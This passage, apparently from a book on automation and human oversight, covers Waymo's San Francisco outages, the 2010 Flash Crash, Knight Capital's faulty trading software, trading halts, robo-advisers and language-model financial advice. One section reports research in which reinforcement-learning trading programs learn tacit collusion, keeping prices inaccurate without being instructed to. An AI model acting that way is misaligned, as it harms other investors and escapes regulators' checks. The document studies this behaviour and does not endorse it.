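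The San Francisco Chronicle obtained the text messages between Lurie and Mawakana, and Mass Transit republished its article as *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026). Lurie's first message, sent at 5:46 pm, about nine minutes before the pause, told Mawakana that a car was blocking a fire engine. He also asked for an update on the fleet. The messages quoted in the article contain no request to suspend the service. That request came in a phone call sometime before 8:24 pm, but the article does not give the exact time.

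At 8:24 pm Mawakana wrote that all the locations were clear and apologised that her staff had not told Lurie sooner. He then asked whether the cars were off the roads completely, so he evidently still did not know more than two hours after the pause. The published record does not show whether the call came before 5:55 pm and prompted the decision, or came later, when Waymo had already stopped taking passengers and was still clearing the streets.

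Waymo was also slow to clear the streets after the pause. Incident reports peaked between 6 pm and 8 pm, and dispatchers were still calling the hotline.

### How the backlog grew

A short calculation shows how a moderate rise in requests can cause long delays. The numbers are illustrative, not Waymo's. Suppose ten agents are free to answer questions from one city and each answer takes a minute, so together they can answer 10 requests a minute. Normally 8 requests arrive each minute, and a car seldom waits long. During a power cut the number rises to 12. The queue then grows by 2 cars a minute, so after an hour its length is

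(12 − 10) × 60 = 120 cars.

The next request has 120 ahead of it. At 10 answers a minute, the car will wait 12 minutes, although requests have risen by only half.

The queue can also remain after the surge in requests ends. If requests fall back to 8 a minute, the agents reduce the queue by only 2 cars a minute and need another hour to clear it. If the company parks the other cars so that no new requests arrive, the agents need 12 minutes. It therefore helps much more to park the cars early than late.

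Real queues are less regular. A waiting car sends no new questions, which slows the growth, but it can block other cars that then need help too. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, saw images of robotaxis blocking one another that evening. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests might have made the delays worse than a staff shortage alone would have.

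Waymo later made changes to reduce the number of requests and react to them faster. An internal alert now warns staff of a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, and the company can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo told the city's supervisors that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but its representative could not say how many people it had added.

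Experts disagreed about the main fault. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance and told the Chronicle that the jams would have cleared if the cars had been allowed to proceed without the extra check. Dropping the check would remove the queue, but it would also remove human review at the junctions where the software is unsure. Whether that is safer depends on how often the agents catch a real mistake, which Waymo has not disclosed.

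In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University concluded from the outage that governments need to regulate how companies use remote assistance. California had already passed a law in 2024 that, from July 2026, requires operators to let first responders reach a person by phone within 30 seconds.

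### Who can stop a fleet

Waymo can suspend service across a whole region, and has done so more readily since the power cut. On 18 November 2026 heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco, and the company paused its Bay Area service shortly after 11 am, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) and other outlets. It had been following the storm for hours and had already reduced the number of cars on the road.

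Even so, the mayor counted at least five cars stuck in flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger said staff took half an hour to move her car remotely into the right-hand lane. Her account does not make clear whether they moved it directly or gave the software guidance that it eventually followed.

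Five days later Waymo suspended the service at 4 am, before the next storms arrived. It had been discussing the forecast with the mayor for several days, according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Waymo could take this precaution because the storms were forecast, but a substation fire comes without warning. Disruptions can also occur at scheduled events. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) lists traffic disruptions involving Waymo's cars during San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026.

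State regulators can order a company to stop. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state after three of the cars drove into a closed construction zone on Highway 101. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May because of the same problem, recalled its fleet, updated the software and returned to freeways from late July. After the order, it restricted freeway driving in its other markets too. The DMV's order will last until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the problem.

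The order also cited a car on Interstate 280 that tried to pass Highway Patrol officers who were holding back traffic. According to Freedom Bunker, several officers had to block it with their cruisers, and the patrol had no communication with Waymo about the incident. Officers at the scene could stop the car only by getting in front of it, although the state could remove the whole fleet from its freeways by written order.

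In 2023 the same department took stronger action against Cruise, a driverless taxi company that General Motors controlled. On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise then paused driverless operations across the country. The taxi service ended after General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

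San Francisco has much less authority, because state agencies hold most of the power to regulate driverless cars. Mayor Lurie could text and phone Waymo's chief executive, but he could not use a city permit to order the cars off the road. The city had relied on such contact before December. During an emergency in June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on calls to the hotline without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

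### The four questions for a driverless taxi

The passenger chooses only the destination. Waymo decides how the car gets there, including how cautiously it drives, within limits set by the state. Waymo also chose the rule that cars wait for confirmation at some dark traffic signals, which it later described as a precaution from its early deployment that needed refining for a larger fleet. Other people on the road had no direct say in the rule, although they suffered much of the disruption when it failed.

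The software makes almost all the decisions about steering and speed. Remote agents effectively decide some of the harder cases, and nobody outside the companies knows how many.

Overriding a driverless car in time is difficult for everyone. A passenger can ask the car to pull over, or get out once it has stopped, but cannot steer it round an obstacle. A remote agent usually becomes involved only after the car has signalled for help, and so cannot correct a mistake the software has not detected. If a child runs into the road, only the software can react quickly enough. There is more time when a car is merely blocking a street, but the December dispatchers spent much of it on hold. Smith argues that a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 4. On that view, the system still relies on a person outside the car as its fallback.

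A passenger can easily stop using the service and take an ordinary taxi, a bus or her own car. The company can stop taking rides within minutes, though clearing its cars from the streets takes longer, and the DMV can suspend its permits. So far the disruption from a pause has been tolerable, because half a million rides a week across 15 cities is a small part of urban travel. That could change if households gave up their cars or cities cut back other transport. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that account for mass dependence on automated vehicles. For now the taxis are more dependent on the city than it is on them, because its firefighters and police have to move them when Waymo's staff cannot.

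## Automated trading in financial markets

Trading programs send orders too quickly for a person to approve each one, whereas a driverless taxi that cannot resolve a problem can stop and wait for a person's answer. In algorithmic trading, a program chooses the timing, price or size of orders. Often a person has decided what to buy or sell, and the program works out how. High-frequency trading is the fastest kind. Firms that do it buy and sell all day, react within thousandths of a second, and hold very little at any one time.

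### How an order book works

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a list of the offers to buy or sell that nobody has yet accepted. A limit order sets the worst price a trader will accept, and it waits in the book if nobody will trade at that price. A market order trades immediately at the best price available.

The E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies, was at the centre of the 2010 crash. One contract is worth $50 times the index. Its price moves in steps, called ticks, of 0.25 index points, or $12.50 per contract.

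Suppose the highest price anyone will pay is 1,100.00, at which buyers want 500 contracts, and the lowest price anyone will accept is 1,100.25. The gap between the two prices is called the spread. If a trader sends a market order to sell 800 contracts, the exchange's software fills 500 at 1,100.00 and the other 300 at lower bids, perhaps 1,099.75, so the sale itself lowers the price. When there are few buy orders, even a modest sale can lower the price a long way.

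The software fills the best-priced orders first, and the earliest first among orders at the same price. A trader who reacts a fraction of a second sooner therefore gets the trade, so firms spend heavily on speed.

### Market-making and execution programs

A market-making program posts a price at which it will buy and a slightly higher price at which it will sell. If it buys an E-mini contract at 1,100.00 and sells it at 1,100.25, the firm earns $12.50 before fees. Other traders benefit because they can trade immediately instead of waiting for someone who wants the opposite trade. The firm loses money if the price falls while it holds contracts, so its program limits how many it holds and lowers both prices when it has bought too many.

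An execution program splits a large order into small ones. A pension fund that sold a million shares at once would use up the best offers to buy and get a poor price for the rest. The program might instead sell an equal number every minute until the market closes, or sell in proportion to how much everyone else is trading.

Some programs of both kinds follow fixed rules that a programmer wrote. Others use machine learning, especially reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and comes to favour those that have earned the most reward, such as profit, so nobody writes the resulting strategy. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey, describes this as a change from automating the execution of human decisions to automating the decisions themselves. A trading program can do great damage without machine learning. The programs at the centre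 of the 2010 crash and the 2012 Knight Capital loss followed fixed rules.

### How much trading is automated

Estimates of the automated share of trading depend heavily on whether they count orders placed by programs, trades with a program on at least one side, or trades with programs on both sides. If programs place 70% of buy orders and 70% of sell orders, and these meet at random, a program is on at least one side of 91% of trades (1 − 0.3 × 0.3) and on both sides of 49%.

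*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, Journal of Finance, 2017) uses records of every E-mini trade on 3–6 May 2010, with a code for each account. Among the accounts that traded a great deal while holding few contracts, it classes the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. On the first three days, an average of about 15 of these accounts were active, out of more than 15,000 in the market, and they did 34% of all trading by volume. That share excludes slower programs, including those that split up large orders.

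Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, have measured automated orders more broadly. In a later comparison of two periods, they found that the automated share had fallen in only one product, a contract on the Nasdaq 100 index (CFTC, 2019). Both studies cover futures and are several years old, so they don't show the current automated share of all trading. For shares, the size of single firms gives some idea of the scale. One broker, Knight Capital, handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012.

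### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. Staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Times below are Eastern.

Prices were already unusually volatile that day, and there were fewer orders than normal in the order book. At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its execution program sold at a rate of 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that did consider price and time.

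High-frequency traders and other firms bought many of the contracts at first. Some of the buyers sold shares at the same time to offset their risk, which spread the fall from futures to the stock market. From 2:41 pm the high-frequency traders were also selling, and the E-mini lost about 3% in four minutes.

Then the fast traders began to pass contracts rapidly among themselves. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 pm they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, but together they bought only about 200 more than they sold. This mattered because the fund company's program sold in proportion to volume. If 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a program following a 9% rule sells 1,800 in the next. If traders pass the same contracts around until volume reaches 100,000, it sells 9,000, although no new buyer has arrived. The rule makes sense only when high volume means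 there are plenty of buyers.

By 2:45:28 pm, buy orders in the book totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. CME Group, which owns the exchange, testified later that month that the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second as several traders sold 1,100 contracts. The spread briefly widened from one tick to 26.

At that moment an automatic safeguard called Stop Logic paused E-mini trading for five seconds. It exists because many traders leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. When there are few buyers, one stop order can push the price down far enough to set off the next. Stop Logic halts trading if such a chain would move the E-mini more than six points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none of them. It then set a new starting price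 by auction, as it does each morning.

Trading resumed at 2:45:33 pm and the price soon began to rise. The fund company's program kept selling during the recovery and finished its order about 20 minutes after it started. By 3:08 pm the E-mini was almost back to its level before the plunge.

The pause did not apply to individual shares, and some continued to fall after 2:45 pm because there were very few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 pm levels. Many of these trades came from small investors' orders. The exchanges cancelled the trades that evening.

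### What the fast traders did and did not cause

Kirilenko and colleagues found no significant change in how high-frequency traders responded to price movements while prices were falling, although a popular explanation at the time was that these traders caused the crash by panicking or withdrawing. For each second, the researchers compared the change in the traders' holdings with recent changes in price, first on the three ordinary days and then during the crash. The relationship between the two did change for the slower market makers.

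The fast traders also could not have absorbed the selling by trading as normal. As a group, they never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. While prices were falling, investors reducing their holdings sold about 34,000 more contracts than investors increasing theirs bought, which is more than eight times that amount.

High-frequency traders may still have done harm. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, as prices fell significantly further. In a 2014 draft of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of others. The published version makes more cautious claims about cause and effect, because prices and holdings influence each other. Its main result is that programs that had worked from Monday to Wednesday did much the same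 thing on Thursday, when one seller was trying to sell far more than they could take, which is perhaps more troubling than a change in behaviour would have been.

Researchers also disagree about how much blame the fund company deserves. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the company's program never sent orders that would trade immediately, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders, which are meant to do so. In 2015 US authorities also accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of adding to the imbalance on the day of the crash by using a program to place large sell orders he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to manipulating the market. The single large sale is well established as part of the crash, but it was probably not the only cause.

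### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital had an ordinary software fault that its staff could not find in time, whereas the events of 6 May 2010 could have happened without any software malfunctioning. The details about Knight come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders and send the pieces to exchanges. The program still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had originally stopped Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

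In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new service at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight's programmers set the new function to start on the signal that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician then copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked, because Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to do so.

From about 8:01 am on the day of the launch, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30 am, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which had no working counter and so kept sending orders after it had filled the original ones.

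SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others by mistake. Closing these positions cost Knight more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the fault.

Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened. The account holding them had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could stop orders. Its monitoring screen fell behind when trading was heavy and sent no automatic alerts. It also did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. Like the plant operators Bainbridge described, Knight's staff had to take over with poor information about what the system was doing.

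Knight's staff guessed that the new code was to blame and made the fault worse by removing it from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then started Power Peg as well. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped the losses without anyone having to understand the fault, but Knight had given its staff no guidance on when to do that.

### Pre-trade limits and trading halts

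Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this kind of accident. The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. It requires brokers to have automatic checks that block an order before it reaches an exchange if the order looks mistaken or duplicated, or would take the firm or a customer past a set financial limit. A broker's chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, five months before the accident, but its wording was defective. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

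Limits at a single broker would not have prevented the crash of 2010, when many firms traded as they intended. Trading halts, which automatically pause a market after a sharp price move, are meant for such crashes. After the crash, CME Group (2010) urged regulators to adopt brief pauses like its own and to set the same price limits across all share markets and their related futures. CME Group had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but some shares continued to fall after the E-mini had steadied, which supports its argument.

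US exchanges now use two main kinds of halt for shares. The first blocks trades in a stock at prices too far from its average over the previous five minutes, with a limit of 5% either way for most large companies. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. The second stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. If it reaches 20%, the market closes for the day.

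Prices fell sharply at the open on 24 August 2015, and single-stock halts interrupted trading nearly 1,300 times that day in more than 470 shares and funds. Many of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Market makers price such a fund from the shares it holds, so its value was harder to judge when some of those shares had stopped trading or had not yet opened. The halts may therefore have discouraged some of the buyers they were meant to attract.

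The market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread. On 16 March it stopped trading almost as soon as the market opened, yet the S&P 500 still ended the day down 12%. This does not mean the halt failed. In 2010 prices recovered because the plunge had come mostly from a shortage of buyers, which a pause can ease by giving them time to arrive. In 2020 investors had good reasons to think companies were worth less, and a pause could not make them want to buy. In April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, the index fell nearly 5% one day and 6% the next. Trading continued because neither fall reached the 7% threshold.

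### Programs that learn to collude

A trading halt responds to sudden price movements, so it would not detect programs that kept prices slightly wrong. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) examined that possibility in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, using a model of a market in which a few speculators have private information about an asset's value. They replaced the speculators with reinforcement-learning programs that traded repeatedly.

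A simplified example shows why such traders could gain by cooperating. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $112. Every 100 shares they buy in total raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

| Shares A buys | Shares B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | $108.00 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| 300 | 300 | $106.00 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
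| 450 | 300 | $107.50 | $2,025 | $1,350 |

If each trader buys the amount that earns her the most given what the other buys, both buy 400. Each would earn more if both bought 300, but then either could gain by secretly buying 450, so this arrangement is stable only if something discourages cheating. It also leaves the price at $106 instead of $108, further from the true value, so other investors learn less from the price.

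Dou and colleagues found that their programs came to trade with this sort of restraint and earned more than they would have under competition, although the programs did not communicate and nobody had instructed them to cooperate. This happened in two ways. In some markets, the programs learned to respond to suspicious price movements by trading aggressively for a time, which punished any program that had bought too much. This worked only when prices did not already reflect information too well. In other markets, restraint arose without punishment because the programs shared a bias in how they learned, which led them to abandon aggressive trading too readily. A program that lost money on a large order through bad luck, for example, might seldom place another. If all the programs do this, they all trade less and profits rise.

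Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves say there was none. His objection is reasonable, especially for the programs that only shared a bias, and it matters legally because a regulator looking for an agreement would not find one. But the effect on other investors is the same whatever the behavior is called.

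*Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026), a study of learning programs that carry out large orders, treats high profits alone as insufficient evidence of collusion. A better test is to force one program to depart from the usual pattern and see whether the others punish it. Researchers can do this in a simulation, but an outside investigator could hardly do it in a live market, where rival firms own the programs.

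These results show that collusion without instructions is possible, but they don't show that it is happening. Real markets have many more traders, changing conditions and competitors who may exploit any restraint. Shared bias is the more worrying of the two explanations because it requires no sophisticated strategy. *Evolution of Market Microstructure* adds that markets can often function even when individual traders are foolish, because their mistakes cancel out. But if many firms train programs on similar data, or use the same underlying model, the programs may all make the same mistake at once.

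### Lower trading costs

The main argument for automation is that it makes trading cheaper. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) tested this in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began to publish its best prices automatically instead of having staff enter them, which made algorithmic trading easier. Because the exchange introduced the change for some stocks before others, the researchers could separate its effect from other events in the market. They found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads, mainly for large companies.

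This is fairly strong evidence because it avoids simply comparing markets with more and less automation, which could mislead if programs are used more where trading is already cheap. However, the study covers an early stage of automation, and its evidence is weaker for small companies' shares. It also cannot show that each later gain in speed has helped investors.

The E-mini's spread is normally one tick, or about 0.025% of a contract's value in 2010, which leaves little room for further savings. Fast traders also impose a cost on slower ones. Kirilenko and colleagues found that on ordinary days high-frequency traders did 34% of the buying that accepted a seller's posted price, but 58% of it just before the price rose. They were often taking the last contracts at the old price before slower sellers could change their offers. Slower market makers may widen their spreads to cover such losses.

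Automation has probably saved most investors money overall, because it has narrowed the spread they pay on every trade and crashes like that of 2010 are rare. But the losses in a crash fall on only some of them. Narrower spreads would have done little to make up for the loss of an investor whose stop order sold her shares at a fraction of their value, had the exchanges not cancelled the trade.

### Who controls automated trading

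The firm that uses a trading program sets the program's aim. The mutual fund company chose to sell at a rate of 9% of trading volume, whatever the price, and its program followed that instruction. A firm that uses a learning program decides less, because it chooses the reward and the training but may not foresee the strategy the program learns. Nobody sets an aim for the market as a whole, though exchanges and regulators write the rules the programs trade under. The crash of 2010 came from the combined effect of many firms' aims and could have happened without any of them intending it.

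Programs choose the individual orders, and the exchange's software determines which of them become trades. People still decide how much money a program may use and when it runs.

Whether a person can override a program in time depends on what has gone wrong. A firm can disconnect its own program within seconds if someone recognises the problem and has authority to act, but Knight's staff did not do so in 45 minutes. No single firm can stop a problem that comes from many firms at once, and the worst of the fall in 2010 took seconds. The five-second pause that ended it gave programs time to place new orders but hardly gave people time to work out what was happening. In fast markets, people mostly exercise control in advance, by setting the limits at which other software will step in. If they set the limits badly or, like Knight, fail to connect them to the orders, they can do little to correct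 the mistake in time.

Exchanges can sometimes cancel trades afterwards, whereas a car crash can't be undone. But cancelling trades reverses only some of the damage. Knight Capital still had to bear most of its losses, and other traders had already acted on the false prices.

Any one firm can give up its trading program and place orders by hand, though it would trade more slowly and often at worse prices. It would be much harder for a whole market to do so, because exchanges no longer have the crowds of human traders who once did the work. Regulators could still change how the programs compete. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), for example, proposed matching orders in batches at short, regular intervals, so that being slightly faster would no longer bring an advantage. Someone saving for a pension cannot opt out, because even if she never uses a trading program, the value of her savings depends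 on prices that these programs help to set.

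## Automated portfolios and investment advice

Many savers rely on an automatic process to choose their investments. They can buy an index fund, which holds whatever a published rule specifies, or use a robo-adviser. More recently, people have begun to ask language models such as ChatGPT. These all work far more slowly than a trading program, but a saver may not notice a poor choice for years.

### Index funds

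An index is a list of investments with a rule for how much weight each one gets. The usual rule weights companies by their total market value. If an index contained only a company worth $300 billion and another worth $100 billion, a fund tracking it would put $75 of every $100 into the first and $25 into the second. If the first company's value then halved, its weight in the index would fall to 60%. The fund's $75 holding would also halve, to $37.50, which is 60% of the remaining $62.50, so the fund would not have to trade.

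An index fund follows a rule that a clerk with a calculator could apply, so it is not AI. Savers still depend on it as they would on AI, because they leave the choice of investments to the fund and rarely check what it holds. People write the rule and sometimes apply it themselves. For example, a committee decides which companies belong in the S&P 500.

According to the Investment Company Institute's *Active and Index Investing, June 2026* (2026), US index funds held $21.88 trillion that month, and active funds, whose managers choose the investments, held $18.83 trillion. Index funds therefore held about 54% of the total. Among funds that hold US shares, they held 63.8%. These percentages don't describe the whole stock market, because many investors own shares directly rather than through funds.

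If index funds disappeared, savers could still invest, but probably at a higher cost. Suppose an index fund charges 0.05% a year, the best alternative charges 0.6%, and both earn 5% before fees. After 30 years, $100,000 would grow to about $426,000 in the index fund and $364,000 in the alternative. On these assumptions, the saver depends on the index fund for about $62,000.

Index investors also depend on active investors, who study companies and trade on what they learn. Without them, the prices that determine an index's weights would gradually stop reflecting what the companies are worth.

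### Robo-advisers

A robo-adviser typically asks about a client's age, savings and goals, and how she would react to a loss. It converts her answers into a level of risk and buys the portfolio designed for that level. Morningstar's *Robo-Advisor Report* (2025) finds that the typical provider uses low-cost index funds, which means many robo-adviser clients are index investors too.

The service then rebalances the portfolio, which means trading to restore the original proportions. If a client has $5,000 in shares and $5,000 in bonds, and the shares fall by 20%, she has $4,000 in shares out of a total of $9,000. To restore the even split, the software sells $500 of bonds and buys $500 of shares. It does this without asking her, at a time when she might have been too nervous to buy.

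Robo-advisers manage far less money than index funds, but a reliable total is hard to find because large firms such as Schwab do not report their robo-advice separately. In a US regulatory filing, Betterment, which specialises in robo-advice, reported about $69.5 billion in 1.34 million accounts, or roughly $52,000 per account.

### Where the provider's judgement enters

The client sees only the questionnaire, but the provider also has to make assumptions about markets, and these can change her portfolio as much as her answers do. A simple textbook formula shows how.

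Suppose an investor divides her money between shares and a safe asset. Let *w* be the share of her money in stocks, *m* the return she expects from stocks above the safe rate (the excess return), and *σ* the volatility of stocks, a measure of how widely their yearly returns vary. Her risk aversion, *γ*, is a number that says how much extra return she needs to accept more risk. She values the portfolio at its expected excess return minus a penalty for risk:

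*wm* − ½*γw*²*σ*²

Adding a little more stock raises this value as long as *m* is greater than *γwσ*². The best share in stocks is therefore the point where the two are equal:

*w* = *m* / (*γσ*²)

With an excess return of 5%, volatility of 18% and risk aversion of 3, this is 0.05 / (3 × 0.18²), or about 51%. The table shows how it changes with the assumptions.

| Expected excess return | Volatility | Risk aversion | Share in stocks |
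|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 3 | 51% |
| 4% | 18% | 3 | 41% |
| 5% | 18% | 2 | 77% |
| 5% | 27% | 3 | 23% |

Lowering the expected return by one percentage point moves about $10,000 of a $100,000 portfolio out of stocks, even though the client's answers are the same. Past returns are not enough to tell whether 4% or 5% is right. If yearly returns are independent and have a volatility of 18%, the average of 100 years of returns has a standard error of 1.8 points (18 / √100), which is larger than the difference between the two figures. The risk aversion of 3 is also partly the provider's choice, because the provider decides which number an answer such as "I would be worried but wait" stands for.

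Commercial services use more elaborate calculations with many kinds of asset, but they face the same choices and don't all make them the same way. Morningstar found that asset allocations vary between providers, so the same person could get noticeably different portfolios from two of them.

The provider may also have a financial interest in the result. In 2022 three Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million to settle SEC charges about the cash that their robo-adviser held for clients. Schwab earned money by lending that cash. It had said that it chose the amount through a careful investment method, but the SEC's head of enforcement said the amount had depended on how much money Schwab wanted to make. The companies neither admitted nor denied the findings.

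### An early test of robo-advice

Robo-advice can still be better than what people would do on their own. "The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising" (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) used data from an Indian brokerage that offered its clients a tool for improving their share portfolios. Clients who had owned shares in only a few companies ended up with shares in more, and their portfolios became less volatile and earned better returns. Clients who were already well diversified gained much less. They ended up with shares in fewer companies and somewhat lower volatility, and they traded more, which can add to costs.

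The tool also reduced some common mistakes in both groups, such as selling shares too soon after they rise while holding on to those that have fallen. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because the clients picked individual shares and had to approve the tool's recommendations, whereas a typical robo-adviser buys funds and trades by itself. But its main lesson probably still applies, which is that the value of automated advice depends on how badly the person would have invested without it.

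### Asking a language model

Surveys suggest that many more people have asked a language model about money than have used a robo-adviser. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which around half of US and UK adults reported using language models for financial guidance. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) cites a narrower finding, that 19% of retail investors in 13 countries use AI tools to select or change investments.

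Investors can use AI without relying on it to make decisions. HSBC's *AI makes investors bolder but human expertise rules at decision time* reports a survey of about 10,000 affluent investors in ten markets. Of these, 73% used AI in finance and investment, but only 12% said it was the most influential factor in their last investment decision. HSBC sells human advice and so has an interest in this result, but the gap is so wide that this interest is unlikely to explain all of it.

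Younger and less experienced investors may rely on AI more. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates investment advice in the UK. Its *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* describes a July 2026 survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. Of these, 38% thought it was fine to base an investment decision solely on AI output, and 86% understood the need to check the sources that AI cites, so at least 24% held both views. 44% mistakenly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% mistakenly expected compensation if the advice went wrong. The FCA's rules don't cover general-purpose chatbots, but they would probably cover a tool built specifically to give financial advice.

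The advice is often sensible. Choukhmane and colleagues asked about 1,000 US adults to write the questions they would ask a language model, then simulated what would happen to people who followed GPT-5.2's answers every year of their lives. Almost all would have more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. They would also own diversified funds rather than individual shares or cryptocurrency, and hold fewer shares as they aged. This is close to standard economic advice and better than what many respondents were doing.

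The simulation also showed weaknesses in GPT-5.2's advice. The model favoured round numbers and simple rules, and recommended sharp spending cuts after a job loss even to people with enough savings to avoid them. It also recommended a larger share in stocks to men than to women. About two-thirds of that difference came from what men and women wrote, but the rest remained when the researchers changed only the stated gender in the questions.

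Language models also give a great deal of weight to one answer, the client's stated tolerance for risk. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) had four GPT models choose portfolios for 1,000 invented clients. For most of the models, that answer accounted for 57–88% of the weight in a statistical model that predicted the recommendations. Income had hardly any effect. GPT-5.4, the newest and largest of the four, gave more weight to other facts.

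However, people do not answer the risk question consistently. In a US survey that asked the same people in 2007 and again in 2009, 41% changed their answer. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent language models the details of 800 households from the survey twice, changing only the risk answer. For households whose answer had changed, the share the models recommended putting in stocks changed by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When the models were asked exactly the same question twice, the share changed by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

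Some movement is reasonable, since a person's attitude to risk can really change, especially across the financial crisis of 2008. But a second set of people, whom researchers had questioned six months apart with no crisis in between, produced similar swings. Bakshi and colleagues estimated how much weight a new answer deserves. The two survey answers had a correlation of 0.47, and other facts about a household, such as age and income, predicted 21% of the variation in the answer. On standard assumptions about measurement error, the weight is

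(0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33

so a change in the answer should move the estimate of a person's true attitude by only about a third as much. The models responded much more strongly than that.

Simply warning a model that the answer was unreliable had a drawback, because it raised the recommended share of stocks from 4% to 22% for clients who had said they were unwilling to take any risk. Having the model ask one follow-up question worked much better, reducing the swing from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client corrected her answer. The clients' replies were scripted, though, and a real client may be just as unsure the second time. The study does not claim that language models advise worse than people, because any adviser who took one uncertain answer too literally would have the same problem.

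Choosing individual shares is harder. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's markets regulator, tested four chatbots and found financial misconceptions and outdated or invented information. The models could beat the market when people guided and supervised them, but savers who need a chatbot's advice often cannot provide that supervision. The models may be more useful for warning investors about fraud. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* found that they recognised investment fraud better than people did, even when the investor had already been persuaded.

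### When many investors use the same model

If large institutions all use the same model to measure risk, an error in the model or a sudden change to it could affect the whole market. The usual example is Aladdin, BlackRock's investment system, which the company also sells to other asset managers, insurers and pension funds. Aladdin tracks what a client owns and estimates how much the client would lose if, for example, interest rates rose. In 2020 the Financial Times counted $21.6 trillion of assets on Aladdin from only about a third of its clients.

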